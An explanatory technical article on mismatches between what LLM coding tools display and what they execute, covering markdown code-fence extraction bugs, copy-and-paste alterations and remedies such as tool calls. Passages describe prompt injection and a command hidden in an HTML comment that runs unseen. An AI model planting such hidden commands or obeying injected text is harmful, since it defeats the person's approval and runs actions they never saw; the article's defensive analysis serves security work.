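# Markdown rendering and mismatches between displayed and executed commands in LLM tools

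## How a model's text becomes both a display and a command

Many tools built on large language models both format the model's text for a person to read and take commands from it to run on that person's computer. Coding assistants are the most familiar example. A developer asks for a change, the model replies with an explanation and a command, and the tool shows the explanation and runs the command, sometimes after asking for permission. Programmers call such a tool an agent when it repeats this cycle, sending the output of each command back to the model.

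One program formats the model's text for display and another runs the command in it, and they interpret the same characters by different rules. The results usually agree. When they don't, there can be a display-execution mismatch, where what a person sees would not lead them to expect what the system runs. The command `echo hello`, which only prints the word "hello", shows how one arises.

### From the reply to the screen

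Suppose that a model sends this reply:

````text
This prints a greeting:

```bash
echo hello
```
````

The reply is in markdown, which is plain text with marks, such as asterisks and backticks, that a program turns into formatted text. John Gruber released markdown in 2004 and wanted the raw text to be readable. The two rows of backticks are code fences, which are lines of three or more backticks or tildes that open or close a block of code. The word after the opening fence labels the block's language, in this case the language of bash, a widely used command program.

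A renderer is the program that turns markdown into what appears on screen. For a web page, it would turn the reply into HTML like this:

```html
<p>This prints a greeting:</p>
<pre><code class="language-bash">echo hello
</code></pre>
```

The browser then draws a line of prose with `echo hello` below it, usually in a box. The fences are gone, and the label remains only as an attribute of the code element, so whether a reader sees it depends on the design of the page. Some chat interfaces print it above the box, and others use it only to choose colours. This matters because, in some tools, the label also determines whether the block runs.

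Programs can also interpret the same markdown differently with little warning to the user. *CommonMark Spec* (MacFarlane, 2024), which aims to define the syntax exactly, gives fourteen examples of questions that Gruber's description leaves open. Implementations had handled these differently, so a document could look different from one website to another. People often don't notice at first because nothing in markdown counts as a syntax error. Even under the spec's stricter rules, any sequence of characters is a valid document, so a renderer will still display text with a missing backtick.

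### From the reply to the shell

Some tools find the command to run by using an extractor, a program that searches a model's reply for it. The coding agent mini-swe-agent worked this way in 2025. Its instructions to the model, reproduced in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025), require exactly one bash block containing one command. If the reply has the wrong format, the agent runs nothing, adds an error message to the conversation and lets the model try again. According to the project's page on PyPI, the index of Python software, the agent uses this approach because it needs no special interface and so works with any model. Zagens, another agent program, scans the model's text for blocks labeled `repl` and runs their contents as Python.

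The alternative is a tool call, a structured message in which the model puts a command in a named field, separate from its prose. In an example from Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a user wants a list of Python files. The model's reply contains text saying it will list the files and a separate field with the command `ls *.py`. The application runs the command in that field without searching the prose. In both methods, the model only writes the command, and another program runs it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* recommends tool calls to any developer who is writing a search pattern to extract a decision from a model's text.

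However, an agent may still search text for a command it received in a tool call. Zeph, an agent with a shell module by Andrei G (2026), accepts both fenced blocks, described in the code as legacy, and tool calls, described as modern. When an ordinary tool call arrives, Zeph wraps the command in a new bash fence and passes the result to the same extractor that searches prose. The command is therefore subject to the rules for fences, even though the model sent it in a separate field.

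Either way, Zeph's extractor returns the bare text `echo hello`. Zeph compares this text with a list of forbidden commands, which includes `sudo` and `curl`. It then looks for any rule that requires an approval prompt, a message that shows a proposed action and asks a person to allow or refuse it. Finally, it checks that any file paths in the command are inside permitted directories. Unless the user has configured stricter settings, `echo hello` passes these checks and Zeph starts bash.

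Bash is a shell, a program that reads lines of commands and starts other programs. The operating system itself does not work with lines of commands. When a program starts, it receives argv, a list of separate strings with the program name first. The Linux Programmer's Manual's *EXECVE(2)* illustrates this with a small program that prints its own argv, one string per line. For Zeph's call to bash, the list would be:

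```text
argv[0]: bash
argv[1]: -c
argv[2]: echo hello
```

At this stage the command is still one string. The `-c` option makes bash treat that string as if someone had typed it. According to GNU's *Shell Operation*, part of the bash manual, the shell then breaks its input into words and operators, groups these into commands, and carries out expansions, such as replacing a pattern with the names of matching files. Here the result is two words, `echo` and `hello`. Bash has its own version of `echo`, so it prints the greeting without starting another program. For `date`, it would normally start a separate program with its own argv.

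Other tools pass the text to the shell differently. Anthropic's sample code keeps one bash process open for the whole conversation and writes each command to its input, so `echo hello` never appears in an argv. A defence that inspects argv would therefore get different results from the two tools, even though the model's reply and the printed greeting are the same.

### The display D(t) and the execution E(t)

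Let t be the complete text of a model's reply, including any command field. The renderer and the rest of the interface turn t into a display, D(t), which the person sees. The extractor, the shell and the operating system turn t into an execution, E(t), which is what the computer does. A mismatch exists when a reader of D(t) would not expect E(t).

The definition is based on what the person expects because comparing strings can flag harmless differences and miss real mismatches. If a directory contains `analysis.py` and `process_data.py`, the shell replaces the pattern in `ls *.py` with those two names, so the argv of `ls` contains words that never appeared on screen. This is not a mismatch, because anyone who knows the shell expects it. A plain `ls` can be a mismatch even when it runs exactly as shown. In a bash session that stays open between commands, as Anthropic's does, an earlier command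 may have changed the working directory without the person noticing, so `ls` lists the wrong directory. The drawback of this definition is that it depends on the reader. An experienced programmer will expect things that a beginner will not, and no program can fully test for expectation.

The same reply, displayed the same way, can run different numbers of commands in different tools. Suppose a reply contains two bash blocks, `echo hello` in one and `date` in the other, which look like two commands on screen. mini-swe-agent requires exactly one block per reply, so it runs neither. Zeph's code goes through every bash block in a reply, so it would run both in turn.

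A command can also run when none was apparent to the reader. Suppose someone asks what `date` does, and the model explains it with an example in a bash block. The reader sees an illustration, but Andrei G's extractor looks only for the fence and its label, so Zeph treats the example like any other command. With tool calls, the prose in a reply might describe a greeting while the command field contains `date`, because the format doesn't require the two to match. If the interface shows only the prose, the person can't see the mismatch.

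A command that fails to run is usually less dangerous than one that runs unexpectedly, but it can still cause harm. A person who wrongly believes that a test has passed or a backup has finished may act on that belief.

### Accidents, design flaws and planted text

Some mismatches begin with an accidental formatting error by the model. In July 2025, callmephilip (2025) reported one in mini-swe-agent and proposed a fix. The model had written a command that itself contained a bash fence, and the agent's parser misread it. This can easily happen when a model writes documentation, which often includes code samples.

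Others come from a design flaw in the tool, such as a rule that misreads reasonable replies or a display that leaves out what matters. Whether a failure is an accident or a design flaw can be debatable, as the discussion of callmephilip's report shows. A member of the project, klieret, replied that the parser was correct because the instructions specified the format and the model could still make the edit in two steps. But klieret also suggested replacing the fence with a special tag that rarely appears in other text. By November 2025 the project offered that option, and klieret expected it to solve the problem in almost all cases. If so, this looks more like a design flaw than a model error, since a different marker removes most of the failures without changing the model.

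The remaining cause is prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an outside source, such as a web page or file, as if it were an instruction. OWASP, a software security non-profit, uses the term more broadly for any prompt that changes a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. For example, a page that an agent has to summarise might contain a sentence telling the model to end its reply with a bash block containing `date`. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) assumes the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the agent produces, including its tool calls, its summaries and the characters it writes to the screen. In that case, an approval prompt is of little use if the agent writes the description in it, because the action and the description come from the same compromised source.

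Better models and clearer instructions can make accidental mismatches rare, which may be enough when no one is trying to cause them. It is not enough against an attacker, who can look for the one unusual reply that a tool misreads and then try to make the model produce it. An accident that seems merely annoying in a bug report may therefore point to a flaw that someone else can exploit.

### Why the power to run commands matters

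In a chat program that cannot run anything, a misread reply usually does little harm. A list may look broken or a line of code may lose its box, but the person still decides what to do next. A tool that runs commands can carry out E(t), with the person's own permissions, before they have finished reading D(t). If the tool asks first, the person relies on the display to decide whether to approve, so an error in the display becomes an error in what they authorise. The effects can also outlast the reply, as in Anthropic's open session, where files, settings and the working directory carry over to later commands.

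The closest established category for the problem is *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, the fifth entry in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. It covers insufficient validation, sanitization and handling of a model's output before it passes to other components. Two of its examples correspond to the two routes described above. In one, output goes directly into a shell, which can let an attacker run code on the machine remotely. In the other, a browser interprets JavaScript or markdown from the model, which can lead to cross-site scripting (XSS), where a page runs text as code instead of displaying it. OWASP considers the damage likely to be greater when the application gives the model more privileges than its users should have, or when it is open to prompt injection through outside content. It advises developers to trust the model no more than any other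 user and to encode output for the place where it will be used.

That advice is sound, but it deals with each destination separately. If a tool displays `echo hello` but runs `date`, checks on either one would pass, because the display contains no script and the command is harmless. The fault is that the two don't match. Improper output handling covers many of the ways a mismatch can arise, but a tool can follow the advice carefully for both the display and the command and still have one.

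### Where the readings separate

Between the model's text and its effects, there are five points where the two readings can separate.

| Point | What happens there | How the readings can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The extractor picks a command out of the reply | It starts or stops at a different place from the renderer |
| Copying | A person copies a command from the screen into a terminal | The renderer has altered a character, such as a quotation mark |
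| Rendering | A browser or terminal draws the reply | Some of the text acts as code, or does not show at all |
| Approval | A person allows or refuses an action | The prompt shows a summary, or only part of the command |
| Automatic checking | A program compares the command with a list of allowed or forbidden ones | It divides the command into words differently from the shell |

With copying, unlike the other methods, a person extracts the command instead of a program. Even a chat program that cannot run commands can therefore cause a mismatch, because the person pastes the rendered text into the shell, and that text may differ from what the model wrote.

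## Code fences: finding the command in the text

To run a command from a model's reply, an extractor has to find where the command starts and ends. The renderer does something similar to display a code block, usually by reading the reply line by line and tracking which block each line belongs to. Many extractors only search for a pattern of characters and ignore the blocks around it. The results agree for a reply with one ordinary bash block, but they can differ when a fence appears inside something else, such as a quotation, a file the model is writing or a hidden comment.

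### The CommonMark rule and a simple search

In MacFarlane's specification, an opening fence is a run of at least three backticks or at least three tildes, with no more than three spaces before it. A label may follow on the same line. The closing fence must use the same character at least as many times, and only spaces or tabs may follow it. The lines in between are literal text. A block that opens with four backticks can therefore contain lines of three backticks, which is how people quote markdown in markdown.

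If a code block has no closing fence, it continues to the end of the document, or of the list item or block quote that contains it. MacFarlane preferred this because the alternative would make parsing much less efficient, and he saw "no real downside" to it. That is reasonable for documents, but in a tool that runs commands, a reply that stopped halfway through a command, perhaps because the model reached its length limit, can look the same on screen as a finished one.

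A typical extractor is much shorter than these rules. In Python it can be one line:

````python
re.findall(r"```bash\n(.*?)```", reply, re.DOTALL)
````

This pattern matches three backticks followed directly by `bash` and a line break, then takes everything up to the next three backticks. It does not check how many backticks opened the surrounding block, or whether the backticks are at the start of a line. The agent KodeAgent uses a similar pattern to find Python code.

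### A quotation that becomes a command

Suppose that a user asks for a draft README, the introductory file of a software project, and the model replies:

`````text
Here is a draft:

````markdown
# Greeter

To see the greeting, run:

```bash
echo hello
```
````
`````

The model has followed the CommonMark rule by giving the outer block a longer fence than the inner one. The two programs treat the lines as follows.

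| Line | CommonMark renderer | Simple search |
|---|---|---|
| Four backticks and `markdown` | Opens a block that only four or more backticks can close | No match, because the label is not `bash` |
| The heading and the instruction | Content | Skipped |
| Three backticks and `bash` | Content, because the line is too short to close the block and has a label | Start of a match |
| `echo hello` | Content | The command |
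| Three backticks | Content, because the line is too short | End of the match |
| Four backticks | Closes the block | Skipped |

The user sees the text of a file, including the inner fences. The extractor returns `echo hello`, and the tool runs it. The command is visible, but nothing on screen suggests that it will run, since the user asked for a draft and the model supplied one.

Counting the blocks does not prevent this. Under mini-swe-agent's rule of exactly one bash block, which Gulati reproduces, the reply passes even though it contains only a quotation, because the simple search finds one bash block in it. A CommonMark parser would find none, because the only block has the label `markdown`. If the README had contained two bash samples, the check would have rejected the reply, but only because there were two.

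Technical documentation often contains one code block nested inside another. *Design*, a note on how the agent gptme takes commands from a model, illustrates the format with a three-backtick Python block inside a four-backtick block. An agent that quoted the page correctly could trigger any extractor that searches for Python blocks without checking whether they are inside another block.

### A fence in a hidden comment

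The README at least put the command in front of the reader. An HTML comment can remove it from the screen:

````text
The draft is ready.

<!--
```bash
date
```
-->
````

Under CommonMark, a line that begins with `<!--` opens a block of raw HTML, which continues through the line that contains `-->`. The renderer copies this block into the page unchanged, without looking for fences inside it. Browsers do not display comments, so the person sees only "The draft is ready." The simple search again finds exactly one bash block and returns `date`.

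Whether the comment stays hidden depends on the renderer. Some interfaces convert the angle brackets into ordinary characters instead of passing HTML to the browser, so the comment and the command appear as text. The extractor's output is the same either way.

Smaller differences between the two sets of rules can make a command run unexpectedly, shorten it or prevent it from running:

| What the reply contains | CommonMark renderer | Simple search |
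|---|---|---|
| A bash block with tildes as fences | Shows a code block | Finds nothing |
| A bash block with no closing fence | Shows a code block | Finds nothing |
| A bash block with four spaces before every line | Shows the fences as part of a code sample | Returns the command |
| A command with three backticks in the middle of a line | Shows the whole command | Returns only the part before the backticks |

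### Files that contain fences: the mini-swe-agent case

The failure that callmephilip reported in mini-swe-agent involved a heredoc, a way of giving a shell command several lines of text. The text continues until a line that contains only a chosen end marker, often `EOF`. In this harmless version, `cat` prints the text that it receives:

`````text
```bash
cat <<'EOF'
To see the greeting, run:

```bash
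echo hello
```
EOF
```
`````

The command should print five lines, including a blank one. The simple search stops at the first three backticks, which belong to the inner opening fence, so bash receives only the `cat` line, the sentence and the blank line. Bash warns that the end marker is missing, then prints the sentence and the blank line. A CommonMark renderer ends the block later, at the bare line of backticks after `echo hello`, because the inner opening fence has a label and so cannot close the block. The screen therefore shows a box that ends with `echo hello`, then `EOF` as ordinary text, then an empty box.

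The intended, displayed and executed commands are now all different. If the command had written the text to a file instead of printing it, the file would be incomplete, but bash would normally still report success. Counting the blocks doesn't reveal the problem either, because the simple search again finds exactly one.

callmephilip linked to an example from actual use. In the two-step workaround that the project member klieret proposed, the model would first write a placeholder such as `TRIPLEBACKTICKSbash` into the file, and then use the text-editing program `sed` to replace the placeholder with real backticks. klieret admitted that this was not the most efficient way.

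klieret, in defending the parser, expected the model to notice the problem itself. But a model that wrote perfectly valid markdown could have the same problem with a simple search. If the outer fence had four backticks, a renderer would show the whole heredoc in one box. The search would still match the last three of those backticks, together with the label, and it would still stop at the inner fence. The model would have to know how the extractor works as well as how markdown works.

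Another commenter, doehyunbaek, posted a version that changes one line of the parser, replacing the fences with XML-style opening and closing tags named `mini_swe_agent_bash`. The parser still requires exactly one match. The project later added a tag option that uses a similar pattern.

It is hard to say how much the old behaviour mattered in practice. mini-SWE-agent's *FAQ* lists the reliance on triple-backtick blocks among the limitations of the default setup, but says that none of these limitations is a problem in practice, citing the agent's high scores on SWE-bench. SWE-bench tasks involve fixing reported bugs in existing software, which rarely requires writing a README. An agent could therefore score well and still fail often at documentation work.

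### Guessing what counts as code: AutoGen

mini-swe-agent at least required the label `bash`. An earlier extractor in AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of agents that exchange messages, also accepted blocks with no label and guessed their language. The project's tests show what it was supposed to do. In them, AutoGen identifies `pip install autogen` as a shell command and `print('hello world')` as Python. With an extra bracket at the end, the Python line becomes "unknown". Microsoft's *autogen.code_utils*, the reference page for these functions, includes a note to make the guessing robust.

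Syntax does not always show which language a piece of text is in. The word `date` is both a valid shell command and a valid Python expression, and a renderer would draw the same unlabelled box for both.

The old extractor had two further rules that readers probably wouldn't expect. If a message contained no code block, it returned the entire message as a code block in an unknown language. If an optional setting was on, it also searched for inline code, which is code that markdown marks within a sentence. It returned `source setup.sh` from "Run `source setup.sh` from terminal", which a person would read as advice to run the command themselves.

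Microsoft later replaced this extractor, and Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._code_executor_agent* contains an early version of the replacement. This version does not guess the language or search for inline code, and if it finds no code block, it asks for one. It still accepts unlabelled blocks, leaving their language empty, and still ends each block at the next three backticks.

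The new pattern misses `echo hello` in the README from the earlier example. Unlike the simple search, it accepts any label, so it starts at the outer fence and stops at the inner one. This produces a block labelled `markdown` that contains the heading and the instruction. The search then resumes after those backticks and finds a second block, which is unlabelled and empty. The command falls between the two blocks. Both patterns stop at the next three backticks, but the simple search returns the quoted command, which is then run.

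The pattern also allows white space, including line breaks, between the opening backticks and the label. If an unlabelled block contains only `date`, the pattern matches `date` as the label and returns an empty command. The extractor then has nothing to run, even though the person sees `date` displayed in a box as a command.

According to Microsoft's version 0.5.3 documentation, the agent checks all messages for code blocks unless the developer limits it to particular senders. It could therefore run a command from a web page that another agent quotes. Microsoft recommends running the code in a Docker container, which isolates it from the rest of the computer. This can limit the damage from a wrongly extracted command but doesn't prevent the extraction.

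### Joined fences: two bugs in gptme

A more careful parser can also miss commands. gptme runs a fenced block if its label names a tool, such as `shell` or `save`. According to gptme's *Tool Formats*, the parser accepts fences of three or more backticks and matches closing fences by length, so it would not make the simple search's mistake with the README. But a model that writes mismatched fences can still cut its own command short, which is why *Tool Formats* calls nested blocks "the classic failure mode" of this approach.

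Bob (2026), in *Autoresearch Finds Codeblock Parser Bugs Through Eval*, describes two bugs that came from a different habit of models. Some of them close one block and open the next without a line break in between:

```````text
```shell
echo hello
``````shell
date
```
```````

The six backticks in the middle are a closing fence joined to an opening fence. gptme's parser treated them as content of the first block and never returned the second. In the other bug, the model wrote a tag directly after a closing fence to mark the start of its reasoning. The parser mistook the tag for the label of a new block and lost the `save` command after the reasoning.

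The fixes make the parser check the text directly after the backticks. If that text looks like another fence or a reasoning tag, the parser ends the current block and treats the rest of the line as a new line.

For the joined fences, the old behaviour was closer to CommonMark. A closing fence cannot have a label, so the specification also treats the six backticks as content, and a renderer would draw a single box containing both commands and the stray backticks. A person who saw it would probably still expect both commands to run. The fix therefore brings gptme closer to what a reader is likely to expect, but further from the specification. Its drawback is that a line CommonMark treats as plain text can now start a command.

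An automated process found both bugs. It proposed changes to gptme, ran a suite of tests after each one and kept only the changes that raised the score. The suite has nine tasks, such as fixing bugs and writing shell pipelines, and a language model judges the results. The score rose from 0.556, or five of nine tasks, to 1.000. Bob notes that the failures had looked as if the agent had not done the task, although the model had written the correct command.

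Nine tasks are too few to show how much the fixes help in general. If each of the four failing tasks had an even chance of passing on any run, for reasons unrelated to the parser, all four would pass together about once in sixteen runs, and the process ran the suite many times. It also selected changes by their score on the same nine tasks, with no separate set to confirm them. The evaluation model changed during the work as well. The suite had reached 0.759 two days earlier with a different model, and Bob attributes the drop to 0.556 to the switch. The score is therefore weak evidence of how often joined fences cause trouble elsewhere. The evidence for the bugs themselves is stronger, because the post includes the text that triggered each of them.

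### How the remedies compare

The main ways to make extraction more reliable are to use a parser that follows the specification, refuse ambiguous replies, use rare delimiters, and use structured tool calls. The table shows how each would handle the three worked examples. The last two rows assume the model puts its real commands in the tag or in the tool call.

| Method | README quotation | Heredoc | Hidden comment |
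|---|---|---|---|
| Simple search | Runs `echo hello` | Cuts the command short | Runs `date` |
| CommonMark parser | Runs nothing | Cuts the command short, at a later line | Runs nothing |
| Simple search that refuses unless it finds one block | Runs `echo hello` | Cuts the command short | Runs `date` |
| Rare tag around each command | Runs nothing | Runs the whole command | Runs nothing, unless the comment contains the tag |
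| Tool calls only | Runs nothing | Runs the whole command | Runs nothing |

Developers can use an existing parser that follows the specification instead of writing their own. rumdl, a program that works with markdown files, uses an existing CommonMark parser to detect code blocks, and its source code lists nested fences and mixed backticks and tildes among the cases this handles. An extractor could do the same, and would then ignore the README's inner block and the hidden comment.

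A code block can end early if the model writes its fence incorrectly. A user's bug report about Google's Gemini, *Nested Markdown code blocks break outer code fences early*, describes a 19-line document that itself contained fences. With an outer fence of three backticks, the displayed block kept only 10 of the lines. With four backticks, it kept all 19. Under the CommonMark rule, the outer block would end there if the inner block ended at that point, so the outer fence was probably too short. The user could not reproduce the problem in three new sessions in October 2026, when Gemini delivered the document in a different view. When a block ends early, a copy button can also copy only part of it, and an approval message that a tool forwards to a chat service can be broken up.

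The parser that extracts commands must also find the same code blocks as the renderer, and markdown programs have not always parsed fences the same way. *A problem with backtick code fences*, an older post on the CommonMark forum, compares how several programs handled three backticks at the end of a line of text. One program, marked, ended the code block there, while five others continued it into the text below. It is safest for the renderer and the extractor to use the output of the same parser. Even then, a correctly parsed bash block may be an illustration, as in the earlier case of a model explaining what `date` does, and the specification has no rule for whether a program should run it.

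hbllmutils, a Python library for handling model output, raises an error if several blocks match the request. This is safer than choosing one of them, and an agent can then ask the model to try again, as mini-swe-agent does. But an extractor can only raise an error if it detects the ambiguity, and the simple search detects none in any of the three worked examples.

A stricter rule would count every fence in the reply, whatever its label or length, and refuse if there were more than two. That would catch the README and the heredoc but not the comment, which contains only two fences. It would also reject many legitimate replies, including almost any in which the model writes documentation, where people most need a remedy. An extractor could instead run a simple search and a CommonMark parser on the same reply and refuse whenever their results differ. This would catch all three examples, but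 it would also cause some unnecessary retries.

**Rare delimiters.** A tag such as mini-swe-agent's solves the heredoc problem because a README is unlikely to contain it. However, an agent working on mini-swe-agent's own code may have to quote the tag. An attacker could also put the tag in a web page, since it is public, and try to make the model repeat it. doehyunbaek's pattern searches the whole reply, including any hidden comments.

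A rare label on an ordinary fence is a weaker form of the same idea. EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_Mini_Agentic*, a benchmark that copies mini-swe-agent's setup, has a text mode in which the model must label its block `mswea_bash_command` so that a quoted bash sample doesn't start a command. But if the extractor stops at the next three backticks, a fence inside a heredoc will still cut the command short.

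Tags can also make the display worse. gptme's XML format puts commands inside `<tool-use>` tags. Under CommonMark, such a tag on a line by itself begins a block of raw HTML, so the renderer does not put the command in a code box, and a browser may join its lines. An interface needs its own code to display these commands properly. In this mode gptme also does not search for fenced blocks, so if a model writes one anyway, the user sees a command that doesn't run. The documentation lists this as a common problem.

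**Structured tool calls.** In a tool call, the heredoc from the earlier example would arrive in a form like this:

````json
{
  "command": "cat <<'EOF'\nTo see the greeting, run:\n\n```bash\necho hello\n```\nEOF"
}
````

The rules of JSON, a standard format for structured data, determine where the string ends. Backticks have no special meaning in JSON, and `\n` stands for a line break, so bash receives the complete command, whatever fences it contains. Some providers also restrict what the model can write so that the arguments fit the declared format, which according to gptme largely eliminates malformed calls.

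Structured tool calls are the most complete remedy for extraction errors, but only if the application keeps the command separate from other text, and some applications don't. gptme converts each structured call back into a line of text containing the tool's name and arguments, then parses that line. It reads the arguments with a library that repairs malformed JSON by guessing what the model meant. gptme's design note from August 2026 says security reviewers should examine this step.

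Zeph wraps such a command in a new bash fence for its extractor, which could bring the heredoc problem back. Zeph rejects any command that contains a backtick, because bash can use backticks to run one command inside another, but it runs this check on the text that the extractor returns. If the extractor stopped at the next three backticks, the shortened command would contain no backticks and would pass the check.

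A bigger gap is that many tools accept fenced blocks alongside tool calls. In its tool-call mode, gptme still parses fenced blocks in the reply so that blocks written by hand continue to work. Its registry selects this mode for 92 of the 111 models it lists. Any of these models could use a tool call for the real command, add a `shell` block to its explanation as an illustration, and have both run. Cline, a coding assistant, moved to native tool calls for newer models in version 3.35 but kept the text-based method for models that do not support them. A user's protection can therefore depend on the model, even if the interface looks the same.

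The text-based methods work with any model and may also improve performance. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, a 2026 benchmark study cited in gptme's design note, compared JSON tool calls with code that the model writes directly. Direct code matched or beat JSON on 11 of 14 models. When irrelevant tool definitions brought the total to 128, average accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points with JSON and rose by 5.5 with direct code. The note acknowledges that this test used single questions and did not measure the long sessions for which gptme prefers fenced blocks.

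Reports on token use also differ. gptme's developers object that JSON tool definitions take up space in every request, whereas Cline reports that moving its definitions out of the prompt cut token use by about 15% per request. Cline also reports far fewer failed operations with one OpenAI model, gpt-5-codex. These figures don't measure how often a tool runs an example by mistake, so they can't show which method is safer.

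A tool could keep most of the benefits by accepting fenced commands only from models that have no other way to send them. In tool-call mode, gptme could run the fenced blocks that a user types and ignore those in the model's prose, which would still serve its purpose for parsing fences in that mode.

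## Commands altered by markdown before a person copies them

People usually copy a command from the rendered page rather than from the text the model wrote. The two normally match when the command is in a code block, because markdown doesn't change the text inside one. In an ordinary sentence, markdown treats some of the command's characters as formatting and removes or replaces them.

The table shows five commands that a model might write in a sentence without backticks. The last one changes only if the renderer has an optional feature called smart punctuation.

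| Source | Display | Copied text | What bash does with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ls a/*.o b/*.txt` | `ls a/.o b/.txt`, partly in italics | `ls a/.o b/.txt` | Looks for two files named `.o` and `.txt` |
| `python __main__.py` | `python main.py`, with "main" in bold | `python main.py` | Runs a different file, if it exists |
| `cat <name>` | `cat` | `cat` | Waits for typed input |
| `echo \*` | `echo *` | `echo *` | Prints file names instead of an asterisk |
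| `ls --all` | `ls –all` | `ls –all` | Looks for a file named `–all` |

### Asterisks, underscores and angle brackets

Under the CommonMark rules, an asterisk's neighbours determine whether it can start or end italics. It can't start them if a space follows it, and it can't end them if a space comes before it. Between two punctuation marks it can do either. In `ls a/*.o b/*.txt`, both asterisks sit between a slash and a full stop, so the renderer produces this:

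```html
<p>ls a/<em>.o b/</em>.txt</p>
```

The original command lists every file ending in `.o` in directory `a` and every file ending in `.txt` in directory `b`. The copied command looks for files named just `.o` and `.txt` in those directories, and usually fails with an error. The simpler command `ls *.o *.txt` keeps its asterisks because an asterisk that follows a space can't end italics. A developer who tested only that command would miss the problem.

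The rules for underscores are stricter, so a name such as `my_file_name` is unchanged. In `python __main__.py`, however, the first pair of underscores follows a space and the second comes before a full stop, so "main" becomes bold and the copied command is `python main.py`. This is more worrying than the lost asterisks because, if a project contains both `__main__.py` and `main.py`, the wrong program runs without any error.

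Angle brackets often mark a placeholder, as in `cat <name>`, where `<name>` stands for a file name. MacFarlane's CommonMark specification treats anything in the form of an HTML tag as raw HTML, whether or not HTML has such a tag. The browser doesn't recognise `<name>` and displays nothing for it, so the reader sees only `cat`, with no sign that the command is incomplete. When run, `cat` waits for input, and the terminal seems to have frozen. If the placeholder had survived, bash would have reported a syntax error. `<your name>` disappears too, because it looks like a tag with an attribute, but `<file_name>` stays, because a tag name can't contain an underscore.

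Renderers handle this example differently. The converter described in *cmark(1)* (MacFarlane, Marti and colleagues, 2020) replaces raw HTML with a comment by default, which is safer for the page but still hides the placeholder. The JavaScript renderer markdown-it disables HTML tags by default, so the placeholder appears as text.

### Backslashes and line breaks

In bash, the backslash in `echo \*` makes the asterisk an ordinary character. Markdown uses backslashes for the same purpose, so the renderer removes it, and the copied command, `echo *`, prints the name of every non-hidden file in the directory.

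Markdown can also change line breaks. If a model writes `echo hello` and `date` on consecutive lines of one paragraph, a browser normally joins them with a space. The copied command, `echo hello date`, prints "hello date" and never runs `date`. Markdown can also split one command into two. A long Bash command can continue on a second line if the first line ends with a backslash, but markdown renders that backslash as a line break, so the copied text becomes two separate commands.

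Markdown can turn a Bash comment into a command. Bash ignores a line that starts with `#`, but markdown displays it as a heading without the `#`. A person who copies the heading made from `# date` therefore gets `date`, which runs as a command.

Backticks around a command prevent nearly all of these changes, but the renderer still replaces line breaks with spaces when a multi-line command is in inline code. The changes therefore matter most when a model mentions a command in passing without backticks, or when a code block ends early and its remaining lines become ordinary text.

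In each of these cases, the shell runs the characters that the person saw, so an expert who read only the command might not be surprised by the result. But most people rely on the explanation beside the command. If the reply says that `ls a/.o b/.txt` lists all the files ending in `.o` and `.txt`, a reader will expect it to do that, so this is still a display-execution mismatch.

### Smart punctuation and mathematics

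To make prose look typeset, cmark's `--smart` option turns two hyphens into an en dash, three into an em dash, and straight quotation marks into curly ones. Many command options begin with two hyphens. If `ls --all` becomes `ls –all`, `ls` looks for a file named `–all`, because it does not treat an en dash as the start of an option. Bash does not treat curly quotation marks as quoting either, so `ls “my file”` looks for two files, `“my` and `file”`, instead of one named `my file`.

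Smart punctuation is off by default in cmark and markdown-it. The *Typography* section of the manual for Pandoc, a document converter, lists it as on by default for Pandoc's own version of markdown. The same reply can therefore contain a working command in one interface and a broken one in another.

Some interfaces also support mathematical notation, which is not part of CommonMark. *[Bug] Markdown parsing issue*, a user's report about Google AI Studio, describes a sentence with two dollar amounts. The interface treated the text between the dollar signs as mathematics and displayed it in italics without spaces. Shell variables also begin with a dollar sign, so `echo $HOME $USER` in a sentence could trigger the same bug.

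### What a copy button copies

A copy button can take its text from the markdown source, which is what the model wrote, or from the rendered page. If the model writes `python __main__.py` in a sentence, a button that copies from the source gives the correct file name, and one that copies from the page gives `main.py`.

Copying from the source is not always safer, however. The person sees `main.py` but pastes `__main__.py`, which in this case is what the model meant. But if the reply contains a hidden comment, like the one with `date` in the previous section, a button that copies the whole reply from the source will include text the person never saw. Copying from the source is better when markdown has accidentally damaged a command, but if someone has planted text in the reply, it is better to copy from the rendered page because the person at least had a chance to read the text visible there.

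A copy button can also add characters. In a tool for building documentation sites, the button added a line break at the end of the code that wasn't there when people selected and copied the code by hand. According to the bug report, *Code copy button adds new line*, this could make a command run as soon as someone pasted it. The developers fixed this in version 9.4.9 by removing white space from the end. One user objected that a final line break is sometimes useful, but the developers kept the change because it helped most people.

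Agents that run in a terminal have a different problem, because selecting text with the mouse copies whatever is in the screen's grid of characters. *How to Clean Up Claude Code Copy-Paste (and Get the Markdown Back)* (2026) explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, breaks long lines at the width of the window and indents what follows. The clipboard receives these breaks and spaces as real characters, so a long command can arrive in the shell as two short ones.

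In *CLI* (2026), a user complained that Cursor's terminal agent had added line numbers and a vertical bar to code blocks. Someone replied that line numbers were now off by default, but that the new default did not apply to older installations. They added that selecting a multi-line command would still pick up the interface's borders, which they called normal for this type of program.

Both agents have a `/copy` command that avoids the grid. Anthropic's *Commands* says it copies Claude Code's last reply or lets the person pick a single code block from it. A user in *Copy Cursor CLI's raw output* says copying a whole reply produces raw markdown. Picking the single block is better for copying a command, since the whole reply also contains the explanation and the fences.

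### Insert buttons: GitLab Duo

Some coding assistants have a button that inserts code into the file a person is editing. This removes the copying step, but the code still passes through several programs before it reaches the file.

The VS Code extension for the assistant GitLab Duo has an "Insert at Cursor" button. GitLab's bug report *VS Code incorrectly renders Duo code blocks, breaking 'Insert at Cursor' functionality* (2025), from May, describes inserted code that contained special characters for HTML tags and other formatting. GitLab's website displayed the same code correctly, so users had to copy it from there. GitLab had fixed the problem around version 17.5, but it came back. GitLab's *Bug Report* (2025), from the same month, describes Duo code blocks that contained HTML tags for colouring the code and HTML codes for characters such as the apostrophe.

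These codes can change what a command does as well as how it looks. HTML can represent an apostrophe as `&#39;`. If `echo 'hello'` reached a script in that form, the line would be:

```text
echo &#39;hello&#39;
```

In bash, `&` runs the command before it in the background, and the `#` that follows starts a comment. The script would print an empty line and continue without an error.

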